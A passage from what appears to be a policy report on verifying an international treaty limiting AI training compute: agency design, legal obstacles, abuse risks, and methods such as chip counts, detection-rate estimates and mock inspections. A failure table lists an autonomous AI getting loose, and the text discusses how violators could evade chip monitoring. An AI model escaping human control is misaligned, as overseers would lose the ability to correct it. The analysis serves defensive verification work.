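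Countries might also join in return for benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency was set up to spread the benefits of nuclear technology as well as inspect it, and Bernabei and colleagues describe proposals for an AI agency with a similar dual role. Members could get access to shared computing power for permitted uses. This would give poorer countries a reason to join, but it would also create more data centres for inspectors to watch.

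Such an agency takes years to build. Bernabei and colleagues count eleven for the International Atomic Energy Agency: seven from the first US proposal for international control of nuclear material to the speech that began serious talks, three of negotiation, and one more before the agency's statute took effect. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need just over half that time to catch up with today's 10²⁶ FLOP models, even at the slowest rate of progress in the earlier table. The United States and China could move faster by agreeing with each other first and inviting others later.

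### Legal limits at home

US export law gives the government little control over chips that stay in the United States. Tang and Tran report that experts in their working group thought conditions on data centres abroad were "quite doable", because the government can attach them to the export. The experts saw harder legal questions about foreign customers who use chips in the United States. A register of domestic chips or a ban on large training runs would almost certainly need a new law.

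Even after a government adopts rules on compute, courts could limit how officials enforce them. Bernabei and colleagues point to the 2016 dispute over a phone used by an attacker in San Bernardino. The FBI demanded that Apple help open it, Apple refused, and the FBI hired someone else to break in before a court could settle whether Apple had to help. Chip companies might similarly challenge an order to build monitoring into their products.

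US courts could also block restrictions on research. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government can still restrict protected speech for sufficiently strong reasons, but it would have to persuade judges that a particular training method was dangerous enough to justify the restriction. China's courts are much weaker, so an agreement could be legally easier to carry out there.

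Nobody yet has a reliable way to check what an uncooperative owner's chips compute, so Bernabei and colleagues were optimistic about the technology when they concluded that the main constraint on compute regulation is political, not technological. They also treated the political problem as one that a decision would solve, although much of the difficulty in the US case came after the decision.

### The danger of a regime that works

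A government that could enforce the draft treaty would know who owned every group of 17 chips, could enter buildings at short notice, and could forbid lines of research. It could use those powers to favour its own companies or harass its critics. It might also keep training in secret after everyone else had stopped, and so gain the advantage the treaty is meant to deny everyone.

The US government has already used much weaker powers for other ends. It took a share of Nvidia's revenue in exchange for allowing H200 sales. Nvidia's board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" before reinstating its chief executive. Warren notes that Emirati officials and entities invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures before G42 received its new access. The sequence doesn't prove that anyone traded one for the other, but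 an official who can grant or refuse access to chips could sell that decision.

People have proposed several safeguards against abuse. Bernabei and colleagues would let monitoring devices collect only what inspectors need to confirm a training run's stated purpose or size, and would keep the training data private. Baker and colleagues would monitor only the largest clusters. Requiring several governments to sign operating licences would also limit abuse, and review by courts and legislatures could catch abuses inside each country.

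Most of these safeguards would weaken a strict ban. Inspectors who never see the data or code will find it harder to recognise a banned method. Monitoring only the largest clusters would miss the small sites that a divided training run would use. Tang and Tran's working group estimated that the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower if a customer could split a job across ten clusters. That would subject more universities and start-ups to monitoring even though they have done nothing wrong.

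The objection is therefore much stronger against the draft treaty than against reporting duties for a few rich companies. Defenders of a ban can reply that AI concentrates power even without regulation, since five companies already own most of the world's AI compute and a superintelligence could give its owner far more control than any inspector has. This is a good reason to want some public control over those companies, but a weaker reason to trust one government with it. The best safeguard is probably for rival governments to run the inspections together, because each has a motive to expose the other's abuses.

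## How can one test whether a regime would work before relying on it?

To work, a regime must keep violators below a dangerous level of capability for as long as governments need, but it does not have to stop every violation. The standard for success therefore depends on what governments are trying to achieve.

### Standards of success

A regime meant to slow a rival works to the extent that it leaves the rival with less compute than it would otherwise have had. A few thousand smuggled chips make little difference. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If Chinese companies could not replace those chips, closing both routes would cut China's compute nearly in half. But if China's stock doubles every nine months, as the world's does, perfect enforcement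 would set it back by only about nine months.

If governments want to delay frontier AI development, declared companies continue at a slower pace, and a hidden project matters mainly if it can overtake them. A hidden project with 50,000 chips would struggle to do that if the declared companies were still using a million.

Under a halt, no declared projects would be running that could stay ahead of a hidden one, so the number of missing chips that can be tolerated depends on the training threshold. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten also list proposals for a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and above 10²⁷ FLOP, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. Reaching these limits in a year at 40% utilisation would take about 80, 800 and 80,000 H100s respectively. A register that missed 50,000 chips might therefore be good enough for the highest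 limit but useless for the lowest.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to stop working first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so searching for large sites could help enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP but would do little to enforce one at 10²⁵.

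### Four measurements

#### Untracked chips

The number of chips outside the regime is

untracked chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips that inspectors have verified

Outside researchers cannot do this subtraction accurately. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. For a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be a range of about 13 to 30 million, while 1% of the stock is only 200,000.

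Manufacturers' records would remove most of this error, but some chips would still be in transit. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, assuming that chips take three months to enter service. Inspectors who counted operating chips on a single day would therefore have found about four million missing, nearly all for innocent reasons. They would have to follow each shipment and raise an alarm only if it did not arrive on time.

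Ownership data can also have the correct total while attributing some chips to the wrong country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of China's total, so they presumably appear under other owners, such as the large "Other" category.

Estimates of the number of missing chips also differ. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025. If the 1.5 gigawatts included cooling and other equipment, the number would be roughly half as large, because data centres use about twice as much power as the chips inside them.

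The unit of measurement also matters, because an H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how many AI agents a chip can run. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI figures showing that the peak speed of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. A regime that also limits copies of existing models would need a second count based on that capacity.

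#### The cheapest violation

A violator will look for the cheapest way round the rules, so a regulator needs to know what that would cost:

cost = hardware + sites, power and staff + concealment + expected penalties

The data would come from black-market prices, engineering experiments, and teams paid to plan violations. At the H100 price used earlier, the hardware needed to complete a GPT-4-sized training run within a year costs about $80 million. That could deter a small company but not a state. For a state, a better measure is how many specialists the project needs and how long it takes.

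Any such estimate is an upper limit, because it covers only the methods someone has thought of. Researchers can improve the estimate by studying unusual methods. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) examines whether a state could train large models in data centres under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Such a study can be useful even if the idea proves impractical, because inspectors can then spend their time elsewhere.

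#### The chance of detection

To calculate a detection rate, a regulator needs to know how many violations it missed. It can estimate this by having two teams search separately and comparing their results. If one team finds 40 undeclared sites, the other finds 30, and 12 sites are on both lists, the total is about

40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams together have found 58, so about 42 remain hidden. The method works only if the teams search independently. If both rely on the same informants, their lists will overlap too much. With 24 sites on both lists, the estimated total would fall to 50, and the regulator would think that only four remained hidden.

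A regulator also needs to know the false alarm rate, but Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

#### The life of the threshold

The time until an unregistered cluster can train a dangerous model depends on how fast algorithms improve. Estimates of that rate range from threefold to 60-fold a year, which put the time at 5.7 and 1.5 years respectively in the earlier example. A government could measure progress more directly if, each year, it gave a skilled team slightly less compute than the threshold and tested the best model the team could train. If the team used 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that had taken 10²⁶ FLOP two years earlier, the compute needed would have fallen tenfold a year.

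The team would have to work in secret, because publishing its methods would help violators. It might also have less talent than a large company or a state project, so its results would be only a lower bound on what a violator could achieve.

### Putting the numbers together

The following figures are assumptions for illustration and do not describe any real regime. Suppose that 1% of a world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents is untracked. In six months at 40% utilisation, those 100,000 chips could perform

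100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 15,800,000 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 20 times the GPT-4-sized run in the earlier examples, but only if one actor gathered all the chips. If 1,000 owners each had 100 chips and worked separately, each could perform 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's ban.

If authorities have a 5% chance of discovering the project each month, the chance that it stays hidden is about 74% for six months (0.95⁶) and 29% for two years (0.95²⁴).

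The assumed stock of 10 million is out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, in which case the missing 1% could perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, matching the annual growth in new sales, it would reach about 50 million by the end of the year, and 1% of it could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months.

The table shows how likely a project is to finish before anyone finds it, assuming that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train.

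| Chips in one project | Time to finish | Chance of finishing, 5% monthly detection | Chance of finishing, 1% monthly detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 2 months | 91% | 98% |
| 200,000 | 5 months | 78% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 61% | 91% |
| 50,000 | 19 months | 37% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 8 years | Less than 1% | 38% |

At a 5% monthly detection rate, reducing the project from 100,000 chips to 10,000 lowers its chance of success from 61% to less than 1%, because it has to stay hidden for much longer. But a smaller site is easier to hide, and if that lowers the detection rate to 1% a month, the chance of success is 38%.

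Better algorithms would also shorten those eight years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the owners of 10,000 chips could wait two years, train for 11 months with the improved methods, and finish in under three years. With a 5% chance of detection each month, their chance of staying hidden that long is about 17%.

#### Is 5% a month realistic?

Nobody knows the true monthly detection rate, but Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of chip diversion. If diverted chips had been in place for a year on average, that would imply a rate of roughly 2.4% a month. A project would then have an 87% chance of staying hidden for six months and a 56% chance of staying hidden for two years. With China's cooperation, the rate could be much higher. But authorities would need a monthly rate of 32% to have a 90% chance of finding a project within six months, which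 is comparable to the nuclear inspectors' goal.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of discovery is the same for every project and every month, but some projects will be much better hidden than others. Suppose half have a 1% monthly chance of discovery and half have a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, and the chance of going undiscovered for six months barely changes, from 0.74 to 0.75, but the chance of going undiscovered for two years rises from 0.29 to 0.45.

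By then, authorities would have found most of the badly hidden projects, and almost nine in ten of those remaining would be well hidden. The chance of finding a remaining project in the next month would be about 2%. A regime that catches careless violators quickly may therefore be much worse at catching careful ones, so its early successes could make it look better than it is.

### How one failure leads to another

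Barnett's classification of failures by how hard they would be to undo has 15 entries:

| Type | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Owners get round chip monitoring | Authorities cannot track existing chips; authorities cannot track new chips | |
| Thresholds | | Developers can train across small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or long inference make thresholds obsolete |
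| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; an AI that can operate without people gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; deterrence is too weak | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between countries change | |

He also marks which failures could cause or worsen others. Eight could directly lead to the development of a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to reverse. One of the eight, states refusing verification, is itself reversible, but it would also worsen all three hardware failures and could cause restrictions on research to fail. A government that focused only on the irreversible failures might therefore neglect their causes.

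Some of the failures reinforce each other. If owners learn to evade chip monitoring, states may refuse to rely on verification, and with less verification, owners can evade monitoring more easily. If restrictions on research fail, someone may develop a dangerous model, which could then do research itself and make the restrictions even harder to enforce. Barnett's entries are judgements about possible connections, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

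These connections matter for any regime that relies on several layers of safeguards. Suppose a regime has six layers, like the one Baker and colleagues propose, and each would miss half of all violations. If the layers failed independently, all six would miss only 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6% of violations. Now suppose that one violation in ten is a small project with a loyal staff at an unknown site, and that every layer misses it. The share that escapes all six rises to

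0.10 + 0.90 × 0.016 ≈ 11%

A seventh layer with the same weakness would leave at least 10% undetected. A new way to find unknown sites would help much more.

Some of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" depend on the same things. Inspectors would analyse data from network taps and power sensors on small computing clusters that both sides trust, so a hidden flaw in those clusters could weaken both layers at once. Designers can look for such problems by listing what each layer depends on and checking for items that appear more than once.

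### Trying it out

A regime's designers can test many of its parts before any treaty exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies volunteer for pilot programmes or run them with government AI institutes. Companies, intelligence agencies or participants in a public contest could then try to defeat whatever the pilots produce.

#### Attacking the hardware

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, proposes a trial period for location verification. Companies would at first choose their own methods, and the Commerce Department could later require the best one. The researchers prefer checks based on signal delay, followed by physical inspections when the results are suspicious. They expect this combination to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they warn that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

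A trial with only honest companies would measure reliability but not security. The department should also give independent teams real chips and offer a large reward for faking a chip's location. If a team succeeded, the amount it spent would help estimate the cost of the cheapest violation. If every team failed with a budget of $1 million, that would be reassuring about smugglers but not about a state that could spend $80 million.

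Some tests show how far a method is from being usable. Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's GB300 chips should run, but in measurements on the model Kimi K3 they reached only about half that speed. Epoch AI was not trying to verify a treaty, and inspectors with access to the machines could do better. But in the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, a much smaller error, mistaking 42% utilisation for 40%, was enough to hide a forbidden training run.

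#### Mock inspections

In a mock inspection, one team hides chips and another tries to find them. Because the organisers know where all the chips are, they can count the misses, which is impossible in real enforcement. If inspectors found 15 of 20 hidden clusters, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. For the organisers to be 95% confident that the rate is at least 90%, inspectors would have to find 29 out of 29 hidden clusters.

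The hiding team should have to imitate a real project, with electricity bills, employees and cover stories. It should also be allowed to show inspectors replicas, the trick alleged in the Super Micro case. An exercise in which hosts just forget to declare a few machines would be far too easy.

Mock inspections should also continue after the site visit, to test whether officials can agree on what the evidence means and act on it in time. In one real case, the United States took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed, although Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police had checked the company's sites and interviewed an executive, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to a detected violation or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

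#### Comparing records

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal suspicious shipments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs agencies may classify or value the same goods differently. The comparison was also possible only because China recorded the imports. If China were enforcing a treaty, smugglers would try to keep their shipments out of its records.

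Malaysia may soon allow a similar check on individual data centres. Its planned disclosure rules for chip imports will also cover electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A site with 10,000 busy H100s should draw about 13 MW. If it drew only 4 MW, most of the chips would be idle, not yet installed, or somewhere else. Replicas would also be easier to spot, since they would use little or no power.

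Volunteer data centres could help measure counting errors. Inspectors would count the chips without seeing the owner's inventory, then compare their count with it. If they checked 3,000 chips and missed none, they could be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than 0.1%. The test would measure only honest mistakes, because a volunteer has no reason to hide chips in another building.

The same sites could test estimates made from outside, such as those that Epoch AI bases on satellite images, permits and company documents. If ten owners let inspectors count their chips, researchers would learn how far off the public estimates were. They could then use the result to judge estimates for sites that inspectors cannot enter.

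#### Exchanges between rivals

Barnett suggests that the United States and China begin by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and information about what their AI systems can do. Many of the locations are already public, so disclosing them would give away little. Each government could then let the other's inspectors count the chips at one civilian site, without either agreeing to any limits.

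Nuclear arms control provides a precedent for testing a regime before relying on it. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. This let both sides compare their methods before they ratified a treaty in 1990 that limited underground tests.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. A pilot exchange would help test this by showing how much access each government would grant and how many inspectors a site needs with only basic equipment. It would reveal less about cheating, because both governments would choose sites where they had nothing to hide.

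### Warning signs

Barnett points out that governments will get no clear signal when they pass a point of no return. They can still decide in advance which results should change their minds, so that they are less tempted to explain away bad results later.

| Measurement | Lowers confidence | Raises confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untracked chips | The number of missing chips grows, even if their share stays the same; a state exempts its military sites | Factory records and inspected stocks agree to within a few thousand chips, after allowing for deliveries |
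| Cheapest violation | Someone extracts a chip's secret key; a public training run across small sites exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP | Well-funded teams repeatedly fail to defeat the hardware, even with physical access |
| Chance of detection | A defector reveals a project that every layer missed | Inspectors find nearly all the clusters that another team has hidden |
| Life of the threshold | A team matches a dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold | Annual trials show that efficiency is improving more slowly |
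| Speed of response | A credible warning goes unanswered for a year | Officials investigate and close a known gap within weeks |

A year without discovered violations should raise confidence only a little. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has a secret project. If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting such a project each month, the project has a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year. If none is found in that year, the official should still think there is a 35% chance that one exists.

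If inspectors discover more violations, cheating may have increased or inspections may have improved. Regular exercises in which inspectors look for hidden test clusters can help distinguish the two. If they find the same share of test clusters as before but twice as many real violations, cheating has probably increased.
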